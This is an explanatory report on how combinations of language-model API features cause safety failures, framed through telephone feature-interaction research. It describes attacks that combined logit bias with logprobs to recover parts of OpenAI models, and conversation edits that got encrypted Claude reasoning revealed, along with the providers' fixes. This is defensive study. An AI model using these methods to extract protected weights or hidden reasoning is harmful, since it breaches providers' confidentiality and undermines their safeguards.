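# Safety failures from combinations of model API features, and how providers can anticipate them

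## What the five features do

An API (application programming interface) lets one company's program use another company's software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their language models this way. A developer's program sends text to the provider's computers, the model running there writes a reply, and the program receives it. Providers also offer optional features, five of which come up repeatedly in published reports of safety problems: the fine-tuning endpoint, prefill, logit bias, structured output and tool calling.

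Each of the five features can pass its own safety tests and still cause harm when a developer combines it with another. Telephone engineers had the same problem about forty years ago as they added services to their exchanges, and called it feature interaction. Whether two features can interfere depends a good deal on where each one acts between the request and the reply.

### One request, token by token

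Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of an email from John Smith, who tells a company that he is interested in its Enterprise plan and would like a demonstration next Tuesday at 2pm. The company's program asks a model to extract the key information from the email so that the program can add it to a customer database.

Software first cuts the email into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually many tens of thousands. The model reads the tokens of the email and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier that token is to come next. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

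pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last two columns of the table show how logit bias and structured output affect the same three tokens.

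| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability with a bias of +2 on C | Probability with C ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | −1.41 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 0.42 | 0 |

A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. Some APIs return logprobs along with the reply. On models that support them, a developer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*. Logprobs give a rough measure of the model's confidence. For example, a program that sorts emails into complaints and enquiries can pass an email to a person when the two labels are almost equally likely.

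### Where each feature acts

The fine-tuning endpoint changes the model before any request arrives. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine which logits it computes for a given text. The provider sets them in training. A developer can upload further examples through the endpoint, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. The company in the example could upload a thousand old emails, each with the record that its staff made from it, and training would shift the weights so that similar records became more probable. Developers usually fine-tune for faster replies, better accuracy and lower cost, the aims listed at the start of OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). By the middle of 2025, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI also offered direct preference optimisation,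 which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts. The endpoint lets the developer, instead of the provider, choose what the model learns from in the last part of its training, and this affects every later request to the private model.

Prefill changes the text that the model continues. The provider's software lays out the whole conversation in order, from the developer's instructions to the user's message to the point where the reply begins. A developer who uses prefill also writes the first words of the reply. The model computes its next logits from all of this text, including the supplied words, and continues from there. For the sales email, the developer might supply an opening curly bracket. That character starts a record in JSON, a plain-text format for data with named fields, so the model writes the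 record without a polite preamble. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written for an earlier generation of its Claude models, recommended this technique and also suggested opening with a character's name to keep the model in role during a long story. Prefill gives the developer control of the opening words, which otherwise come from the model as the provider trained it.

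The API applies logit bias after the model computes its logits and before it samples a token. The developer specifies a token and a number, and the API adds the number to that token's logit. In the three-token example, a bias of +2 raises C's logit from 0 to 2, equal to A's, and the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. A is still 2.7 times as likely as B because their logits haven't changed. Biasing a single token by b multiplies its odds against all the others by exp(b), so a bias of +2 multiplies them by about 7.4. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and exp(100) is more than 10⁴³, which is consistent with the company's description of the two ends of the range as a ban and an exclusive selection.

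The everyday uses are modest adjustments to word choice. In OpenAI's example, a model writing a sentence about making soup might use "saucepan" if the word "pot" is discouraged. A small positive bias can similarly encourage a preferred term. However, a strong negative bias on one token does not guarantee that the word never appears, because tokens do not correspond exactly to words. "Pot" with a space before it can be a different token from "pot" without one, a capital letter can change the split again, and a rarer word may consist of several tokens that other words share. Still, the developer can adjust by hand scores that the provider's training used to determine alone, and can do so for one request without changing the weights.

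Structured output restricts the list of allowed tokens. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields the reply must contain and the type of value in each. The schema for John Smith's email has four fields: a name, an email address, a plan, and a true-or-false answer to whether the customer asked for a demonstration. Anthropic compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can come next, and enforces it through constrained decoding. In each round, the software rules out any token that would make the reply invalid. Softmax then runs over the remaining tokens, so A and B share all the probability in the table's last column. The allowed tokens change from one position to the next, so the model can write almost any text in the name field but only true or false in the demonstration field.

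Developers use structured outputs to keep their programs from breaking. Without the feature, a model can leave out a field or misplace a bracket, and the program that receives the reply fails to read it. Google's *Structured outputs* lists pulling names and dates out of text, sorting text into fixed categories, and preparing inputs for other software as good uses. The developer, rather than the model, chooses the form of the reply. In Anthropic's version, the grammar applies to the direct reply but not to any reasoning the model does first. If the model declines a request, the refusal also takes precedence over the schema, so a developer's program has to be ready for a reply in the wrong format.

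Tool calling lets software act on the model's output. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. If the company connects its calendar, the model can reply with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the calendar tool and the slot to look up. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so the company's program reads the call, checks the calendar and sends back the result. The model then continues its response, perhaps by drafting an answer to John Smith. Other tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's computers.

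A developer can often leave the choice of tool to the model, require a tool call, or forbid tool calls altogether. OpenAI advises developers to check a call's inputs before acting on them, because the model does not always write valid JSON and sometimes invents inputs that are not in the schema. Checking matters because the developer decides what actions a tool call triggers, and some of those actions happen in systems that the provider does not run. Without tools, a provider can mostly expect its text to go to a reader.

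### Where the safeguards sit

Providers place safeguards at several points on the same path. The first is in the model's weights, which providers train to refuse certain requests. A refusal can appear as ordinary text or as a signal in the API's response. OpenAI's response format has a separate field for the refusal message, and the Claude API gives "refusal" as the reason the reply stopped. A developer's fine-tuning job changes the same weights that hold this safeguard.

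A classifier is a program, separate from the main model and often a smaller model itself, that assigns text to categories such as harmful and harmless. A provider can run one on the request, the reply, or both, and developers can control some of the settings. Google's *Generating content* describes safety settings for categories such as hate speech and harassment. The Gemini API applies these settings to both input and output, and developers can replace Google's default threshold for a category with their own. Since June 2026, developers using OpenAI's API have been able to request moderation results for the input and output in the same response. OpenAI's documented settings let developers choose between scoring the text and blocking it.

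Anthropic runs its own classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest generally available Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, each refusal comes with a category label, such as biology. The billing rules in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* distinguish refusals that arrive before the model has written anything from those that arrive partway through a reply. Developers can have the API retry many declined requests on another Claude model.

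Long tasks that use tools have led to checks that run alongside the work. OpenAI monitors agent work by GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for signs of misalignment (roughly, conduct at odds with what people asked for). These checks can stop a conversation for review, but they run asynchronously, so an action may already have happened by the time a check flags it. OpenAI's interface for building agents also lets developers have a second model approve or deny certain tool requests before they go ahead.

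With fine-tuning, a provider can also inspect the developer's examples before training starts and test the finished private model before the developer can use it. However, inspecting the examples doesn't show what requests the developer will later send or which other features those requests will use.

The last group of safeguards applies to accounts. OpenAI lets developers send a stable, anonymised identifier for each end user, to help it find people who break its usage policies. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a company that resells access tell Anthropic which customer a request comes from. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer without affecting the reseller's other customers. Both companies also limit some models to organisations they have approved. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only verified organisations can use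 it. OpenAI has similar programmes for its specialised biology and cybersecurity models.

### What providers offer in late 2026

Tool calling and structured output are now standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini models support both. The details vary, even within one company. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI directs developers who want tool calling on GPT-6 Astra to the newer Responses interface, although the model also works through the older Chat Completions interface. Anthropic does not let developers force a tool call on Fable 5.2, and it does not offer structured output to organisations that manage their own encryption keys.

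The other three features are harder to get. Prefill was mainly a Claude feature, and Fable 5.2 now answers a prefilled request with an error. OpenAI's Chat Completions reference lists no prefill setting. It does list logit bias, but only some models accept it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 guide does not mention it. Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's software use Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores logit bias. The program gets a normal reply and no error, so a careless developer could believe that the bias had worked.

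Logprobs have also become less available. GPT-6 Astra does not return them, and the GPT-6 models that let developers turn reasoning off return them only when it is off. Google's cloud platform still has fields for them in its model settings.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and in July it cut off those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new training job there. Existing private models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that will happen on 14 January 2027, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that date. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, has promised current customers more time to train GPT-4o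 and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Google's Gemini reference also mentions tuned models and directs developers to a tuning guide.

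## What a feature interaction is and when it is a safety failure

Telephone companies could offer optional features once computers began to control their switches in the 1960s. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes the resulting system as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the base service that lets people talk to each other and each F is an optional feature that customers can subscribe to. A model API has a similar structure, with features such as prefill and logit bias added to a base service.

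*Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999) traces the phrase "feature interaction" to about 1983, when Bellcore, an American telephone research company, published a large set of feature descriptions. Catalogues eventually listed hundreds of features, and even one hundred features make 4,950 pairs. Companies were also rushing to sell new features, outside firms had begun to write some of them, and the software ran on more and more separate machines. *Feature Interactions* (Apel, Atlee and colleagues, 2014) dates the industry's crisis to the late 1980s. Researchers held the first Feature Interaction Workshop in 1992 and met regularly from then on. The same problem later appeared in cars, internet services and product lines, which are families of programs that share a set of parts.

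In a simple case, a telephone customer has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. If a second call comes in while the customer is talking, call waiting would alert the customer and let the new caller wait, while call forwarding would send the new caller to another number. The exchange can't do both, so the customer loses something they signed up for, as Calder, Kolberg and colleagues point out in *Feature Interaction* (2002). Developers usually built and tested such features separately, so neither team would have seen the clash.

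Apel and colleagues say a feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature affects the behaviour of another. They add that the interaction is often hard to deduce from the features themselves. Under the textbook definition that Thüm teaches in a 2026 lecture course, it must be hard to deduce. The wider definition from Apel and colleagues is more useful for safety, because a harmful combination does just as much damage if an engineer could have predicted it.

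### Alice, Bob and Carol

Calder and colleagues give a subtler example with three people. Alice's line has call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to a list of numbers that includes Carol's. Bob has set call forwarding on busy to send his calls to Carol's number. Alice calls Bob while he is on another call.

Suppose Alice's exchange checks only the number she dials. Bob's number is not on the list, so the call goes through. Bob's forwarding then sends it to Carol, connecting Alice's line to a phone it is not allowed to call. Bob's exchange could refuse to forward the call, but then Bob's feature would fail. Problems like this are hard to find because the two features belong to different customers and act at different stages of the call, possibly on different machines.

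Many researchers use the same formal test for an interaction. Calder and colleagues write it like this:

If F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂, does F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂?

- F₁ and F₂ are the two features, each running on top of the base service. Here F₁ is Alice's call screening and F₂ is Bob's call forwarding.
- φ₁ and φ₂ (the Greek letter phi) are properties, meaning statements about behaviour that are either true or false. φ₁ is "Alice's line never connects to Carol's". φ₂ is "if Bob's line is busy, a call to Bob goes to Carol".
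- ⊨ means "satisfies". F₁ ⊨ φ₁ means that φ₁ is true in every situation that can arise when call screening is the only feature in use.
- ⊕ combines the features on one service, under whatever rules the engineers have chosen for order and priority.
- ∧ means "and", so φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true only when both properties are true.

If the answer is no, the features interact. In the example, they interact when Alice calls Bob's busy line, because φ₂ requires the network to connect Alice to Carol and φ₁ forbids it. No choice of ⊕ can satisfy both, so the engineers have to weaken one of the properties, perhaps by adding an exception to Bob's forwarding for callers who have screened the destination.

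Sometimes changing ⊕, the way the features are combined, is enough to fix an interaction. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" in a post with weather information. The other turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a smiley, and the reader sees a mangled tag instead of the weather. Both plugins work if WordPress always runs the weather plugin first.

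The test is hard to apply because "every situation" can mean an enormous number of combinations of callers, lines and timings. Calder and colleagues found that only a few of the methods they reviewed could check them all, while most examined selected behaviours. The result also depends on which properties someone thought to write down.

### A requirement that neither feature has

An email example by the researcher Robert Hall shows how two features can pass the formal test and still cause trouble. In the version in *Feature interaction* (Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh, 2008), a university's mailing list for postgraduates sends every message it receives to all members. One member, Armstrong, is on holiday and has switched on an automatic reply.

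Someone writes to the list, and Armstrong's copy triggers the automatic reply. The reply goes to the list's address rather than to the original sender. The list sends it to every member, including Armstrong, whose mailbox replies again, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

The list is supposed to pass on every message it receives, and the automatic reply is supposed to answer incoming mail while its owner is away. Both do, so φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true and the formal test finds no interaction. But the combination breaks a different requirement, ψ (psi), that one message must not set off an endless stream of others. Nhlabatsi and colleagues conclude that engineers should also check the combined effect of two features against "a third requirement". In the same notation, F₁ ⊨ ψ and F₂ ⊨ ψ, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ ψ, where ⊭ means "does not satisfy".

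Adding ψ to the properties of both features would let the original test catch the loop. However, someone has to think of ψ first, and the team that writes an automatic reply has no particular reason to think about mailing lists.

A safety requirement on a model API often states what the whole service must not do, whichever features are in use. The requirements for individual features are narrower. Logit bias works correctly if the API adds the developer's number to the right logit, and structured output works correctly if the reply fits the schema. Neither requirement covers harmful content or confidential information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives examples of requirements on whole systems, such as keeping information confidential whatever text the system retrieves, or limiting an agent to authorised tools. The survey also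 finds that current defences rarely remain effective when combined. For example, a content classifier and a tool's input schema can each work well in isolation but fail as parts of one long interaction.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this for AI agents. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires two abilities, and each of two agents has only one of them. Neither agent can reach the outcome alone, but together they can. Checking each agent separately therefore does not guarantee that the pair is safe. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, which matters a little because a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old.

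The paper also looks at 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for models that use tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. Such steps are also ordinary in useful work, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations cause harm. Kästner and colleagues are less worried about combinations in practice. They observe that most plugins for WordPress or Chrome work well together, although nobody has checked every combination, and that engineers have to build large systems out of parts.

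### When somebody exploits the combination

The loop on the mailing list is an accident, but Nhlabatsi and colleagues were mainly interested in interactions that an attacker could use. Their opening example is a car with an alarm system that keeps the doors locked and a crash protection system that unlocks them after an impact on the front bumper, so that people can get out. While the car is standing at a junction with its doors locked, a thief hits the bumper with a hammer, the crash system unlocks the doors, and the thief gets in.

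The example is hypothetical, but it shows why finding an interaction may be easier than fixing it. Giving the alarm system priority would keep the thief out, but it could also keep rescuers out after a real crash, so the designers would need a way to tell a crash from a hammer blow. The unlocking feature works as intended here, and the attacker only has to create the conditions that trigger it.

Another of their examples is a leak of private information. Alice withholds her number when she calls Bob. Bob returns the call using a feature that doesn't show him the number, but another feature lists every number he dials on an itemised bill, so Alice's number appears there. The leak requires all three features. Without call return, the bill would have no entry for Alice's number, and without itemised billing, Bob would never see it. If Alice had not withheld her number, its appearance on the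 bill would not be a leak.

Nhlabatsi and colleagues conclude that engineers can look for security failures with the same methods they use for other interactions, because the difference is in the consequences. They support this with worked scenarios and a review of other people's methods, but no trial on a real product. They do cite Ross Anderson's book *Security Engineering* for telephone cases that attackers exploited.

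*Software Security Vulnerabilities Seen As Feature Interactions* (Jourdan, about 2009) starts from the 2007 list of the ten most common web vulnerabilities by OWASP, a web security group. Jourdan set aside seven that mostly concerned things like bad configuration or misuse of cryptography, and found that the other three were all feature interactions. So was clickjacking, a newer problem at the time, in which a malicious page gets visitors to click on something in another page that they can't properly see.

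Two of the three categories were types of injection, in which one program accepts text from users and passes it to another program that treats some of the text it receives as instructions. Both behaviours are useful, and each program can be safe by itself, but connecting them without proper controls lets a user's text act as a command. Jourdan complains that security specialists discovered this problem about half a dozen times, under different names, because they kept treating each case separately. A program that is safe today can also become part of a vulnerability when somebody connects it to a new program, and so can a feature of a model API when the provider adds another feature.

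Jourdan classified these vulnerabilities after other people had found them, and used a broad idea of what a feature is. The classification is good evidence that the vulnerabilities fit the concept of a feature interaction, but weaker evidence that searching for feature interactions would have found them earlier.

### What does not count as a harmful interaction

A failure is an interaction only if no single feature causes it alone. Nhlabatsi and colleagues say a core property of the problem is that both features meet their requirements in isolation, and Zave likewise starts from the condition that each feature works correctly when it is the only one switched on. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to try the base service, each feature separately, and the combination. The table shows some possible results for a safety requirement ψ.

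| Base service alone | With F₁ only | With F₂ only | With both | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets ψ | Meets ψ | Meets ψ | Breaks ψ | Harmful interaction |
| Meets ψ | Breaks ψ | Meets ψ | Breaks ψ | Failure of F₁ |
| Breaks ψ | Breaks ψ | Breaks ψ | Breaks ψ | Failure of the base service |
| Meets ψ | Breaks ψ | Meets ψ | Meets ψ | Failure of F₁, and a helpful interaction |

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers harmful requests even when a developer uses no other feature. That is a failure of fine-tuning, even if the developer noticed it while using tools. Restricting the combination of fine-tuning and tools would leave the fault in place for everyone who uses fine-tuning alone. If a report gives only the result with both features switched on, the provider cannot tell whether the failure comes from one feature or from the combination.

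Many interactions are good. Zave says this point "cannot be overemphasized", since most of the literature assumes the opposite. In one of her examples, Bob keeps a directory of nicknames for speed dialling, and his phone also uses it to show "Alice" instead of a number when Alice calls. The directory changes what caller identification does, presumably in a way Bob likes.

Engineers sometimes create an interaction on purpose. A telephone customer may have several features for handling calls to a busy line, such as forwarding and voicemail. The telephone system can give each one a priority and run only the one with the highest. The lower-priority feature then does nothing, although its own description calls for it to act. This is an interaction by the formal test, because one of the two properties fails. But the designers intended it, and it lets them add another busy-line feature without rewriting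 the old ones. Anthropic's rule that a refusal takes precedence over a developer's schema is a similarly deliberate choice.

It can be unclear whether an interaction is good or bad. Suppose Alice forwards calls to Bob, and Bob forwards calls to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is Alice's secretary, a call for Alice should reach Carol's phone, because Bob is sitting there today. But if Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing Bob's office, and Carol is Bob's secretary, Carol should not get Alice's calls. The features and settings are identical in both cases, so studying the software would not show whether the call should reach Carol's phone.

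Zave notes that an interaction is always bad if it breaks a well-established principle of the whole system, but that telephony has very few such principles. Model providers have more to start from when writing safety requirements, because they already train their models to refuse certain requests and publish rules on what customers may do. An interaction that breaks one of these requirements is a safety failure, and the provider can recognize it without knowing what the developer intended.

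### Where language models differ from telephones

Apel and colleagues caution that the early research relied on assumptions that hold only for telephone systems, including that engineers can describe precisely what the system should do. Engineers can still do this for some API features, since anyone can check whether a reply fits a schema, but nobody has a comparable description of the correct reply to every possible request.

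Kästner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a photo-captioning system that Besmira Nushi and others studied in 2017. The system chains three learned models. The first lists the objects in the picture, the second writes 500 candidate sentences from that list, and the third picks one. For one photograph, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture contained no blender. The first model had detected a blender with low confidence, the second had written an implausible phrase, and the third had chosen it anyway, so it is hard to say which of them failed.

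For another photograph, the researchers corrected the object detector's output by hand, and the caption got worse. The original caption described a teddy bear on a computer, and the new one described a person wearing glasses and holding the teddy bear, but the photograph showed neither a computer nor a person. In a program that calculates taxes, by contrast, each part gives a right or a wrong answer, so correcting one part should never make the whole less correct.

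This is partly a difference of degree. Kästner and colleagues admit that most ordinary software has informal or incomplete specifications, and that some has no written specification. They think a learned model can have a partial one, such as a fairness requirement that it must always meet. A safety requirement is also a partial specification, because it rules out some bad replies without defining a good one. Kästner and colleagues are writing about combinations of whole components. Machine learning researchers also use "feature interaction" for the way input variables combine inside a single model, which is an unrelated topic.

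Telephone researchers also commonly assumed the system was deterministic. In the model by Areces and colleagues, lifting the receiver or dialling a number always moves the system from its current state to one particular new state. A language model usually draws its tokens at random, so the same request can get a refusal in one run and an answer in the next.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), running each request 20 times per model, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens more probable, and at 0 the software picks the most likely token. Another model then labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the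 model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Even at temperature 0, about 5% to 12% did.

Some of this variation comes from the labelling. For two of the models, Larsen had two judges label the replies, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of them. For one of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with mixed labels was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other. The requirement is therefore somewhat blurry, unlike "Alice's line never connects to Carol's". The instability was also concentrated in borderline cases. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group for Llama, while its responses to requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. Larsen did not test larger commercial models, which may well behave differently.

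Results vary even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that token probabilities shift slightly with the type of chip and with the number of requests the computer processes together. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 move noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly move. Providers could remove this source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the AI company Thinking Machines Lab redesigned the calculations so that a prompt gives identical output every time, however many other requests the computer is handling. The paper argues against making this the standard for safety tests, because one fixed answer per prompt can make a model look more robust than it is.

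For a feature interaction, "satisfies" can no longer mean "in every situation", so a tester has to ask whether the combination fails more often than the base service or either feature alone. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each reply as a separate trial with some probability of failure, and estimates that probability by sending the same prompt many times. Models that score similarly on a conventional test with only a few runs per prompt could have quite different failure rates under repetition. If a combination of features fails once in a thousand requests, three test runs will miss the problem 99.7% of the time, but a million customer requests will produce about a thousand failures.

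## Combinations that revealed information providers meant to hide

The best-documented interaction between two features of a model API is between logit bias and logprobs. In early 2024, two groups of researchers separately showed that a developer could combine them to learn facts about OpenAI's models that the company kept secret. In 2026, Anthropic changed its API to stop developers from using another combination to read reasoning that the company encrypts. Both cases involve a confidentiality requirement, which is that developers must not be able to find out certain information, whichever features they use.

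### Logit bias and logprobs

A language model's final layer is a large grid of weights. The model multiplies a list of internal numbers by this grid to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The length of the list is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and wider models usually have more weights in total. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in API fees. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

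Logit bias let a developer shift the score of any token, and logprobs showed how the probabilities changed. Researchers compared many of these results to work out scores that the API never returned directly. They could then use those scores to reconstruct the layer that produced them.

The widths were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Nobody had confirmed these figures before, and the researchers published them because OpenAI had already retired both models. OpenAI confirmed the researchers' figure for gpt-3.5-turbo but asked them not to disclose it. Finding the width cost about $200 for one version of that model and $800 for another. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but they didn't do it because they wanted to protect the weights.

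The researchers recovered one layer, a small part of each model. The copy was inexact because the method leaves the layer's internal coordinates unknown. After they aligned their version with the real one, the typical error in a weight was 0.0007 or less. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer.

The team included people from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. It tested five models, all from OpenAI, because those were the only commercial models it could get advance permission to test. OpenAI approved the work before the researchers extracted any weights, and it helped them check the results. The researchers then deleted all the data from the attack.

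The researchers give a timeline in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They found the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. In December they told every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant worked on them. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day wait, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited what developers could do with logit bias and logprobs in the same request. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

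OpenAI kept both features but stopped the bias from affecting the logprobs that the API returns. In the three-token example from the start, a bias of +2 raises token C's probability from 0.09 to 0.42. Before the change, a developer who asked for C's logprob would have received −0.86, the logarithm of 0.42. After it, the API would return −2.41, the logprob without the bias, even though it would still sample C 42% of the time. In the notation of the formal test, OpenAI changed ⊕ and left F₁ and F₂ mostly alone.

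Some developers noticed the change. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer who had been using logit bias to limit the returned logprobs to the tokens of interest asked for a workaround. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that the API could now return logprobs for 20 tokens at each position, up from five. OpenAI had already made a similar restriction in 2023. Carlini and colleagues mention that it stopped developers from combining logprobs with echo, a setting that returns the developer's prompt along with the reply, though developers could still use either one alone.

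### How much the 2024 changes protected

Carlini and colleagues found that logit bias could reveal the scores without any logprobs, but that having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Whether this counts as a failure of the combination depends on how the provider writes the requirement. If nobody may ever learn the final layer, logit bias alone violates the requirement. If learning it only has to cost more than it is worth, the combination matters a great deal, because it cut the price of attacking ada to about $4.

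Separating the features made the attack harder still but, as the researchers acknowledge, not impossible. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) later supported this by showing that logit bias can reveal information about the scores even when an API returns no probabilities.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found nearly the same method at the same time, were also sceptical of OpenAI's change. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they argued that the change relied on the attack being too slow to be worthwhile, and that their own improvements made it faster.

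They also published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They measured it at between 4,600 and 4,650 but settled on 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two (or sums of them) and any corrupted data would have raised the measurement. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo did too. That guess would be wrong if it were a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more weights for its width. The estimate gave the public a rough figure for the width, which OpenAI had asked the other team to withhold.

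By 2026, outsiders had to work much harder to infer a model's dimensions. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assumed an API that offers no logit bias and returns a logprob only for the token the model produced. They tried to recover the dimensions of 32 open models, whose true sizes are public. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average, though four were exactly right. To estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, they also measured how long each model took to start replying. Those estimates were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion weights.

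For models with billions of weights, the method needed more than 200 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000, compared with the $200 it cost to find a model's exact width in 2024. The restrictions seem to have made the attack too expensive to be commercially worthwhile, although Ellis and colleagues did not run it on a commercial model.

### Thinking blocks and editable conversations

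Claude models reason before they give a final answer. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning as a thinking block, which is encrypted so the developer can't read it. On the next turn, the developer's program sends the block back with the rest of the conversation, so Claude can build on its earlier reasoning.

Developers can also edit a conversation before sending it back. A program might replace old messages with a summary when a conversation gets too long, insert a reminder, or change the list of tools partway through a task. These edits are ordinary, but according to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the part of the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

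A few months earlier, the cryptographer Matthew Green had warned providers about thinking blocks. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), he reported that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted reasoning from a different conversation, or even a different account. Green told both companies through their bug bounty programmes. OpenAI could not reproduce the result. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications but might tell developers to be more careful. Green thought that was reasonable, since he had found no serious way to exploit the flaw, but he still urged providers to fix it before somebody else found one.

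In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) exposed hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They also found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses in logs that real users had shared publicly. After they told the providers, they could no longer launch the attacks.

Anthropic's API now checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced each thinking block, and returns an error if anything has changed. A developer can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude then answers without that reasoning and may use many more tokens. Whether the check applies depends on the model and when the customer opened the account.

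| Model | Accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Applies | Applies |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Does not apply | Applies |

The same dates apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. Established customers on the older models therefore do not have to rewrite their programs, but the rule leaves some accounts uncovered.

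Two other restrictions apply when someone moves a thinking block to a different model or account. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, each model can read blocks only from certain other models. Opus 5.5, for example, can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it limits transfers from more advanced models to less capable ones because the latter have weaker safeguards. Thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that created them or in a linked one. In any other account, the API drops the block without returning an error. This account restriction is close to what Green had recommended in May.

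The restrictions also affect retries on a different model, which have nothing to do with copying. When a Claude model declines a request and the API sends it to another one, the second model cannot read the first one's reasoning, so it has to start over.

### Information returned to the developer is a feature too

In these cases the secret came out through something the API sent back, which is as much a feature as a setting such as a bias or a schema. Logprobs and thinking blocks both worked properly. The logprobs were accurate, and the provider's software would detect any change Green made to an encrypted block. The requirement that failed was to protect the provider's secrets, and it belonged to neither feature, as in the mailing-list example. The itemised telephone bill that exposed Alice's number is an even closer match, because it too was a record the company sent to its customer.

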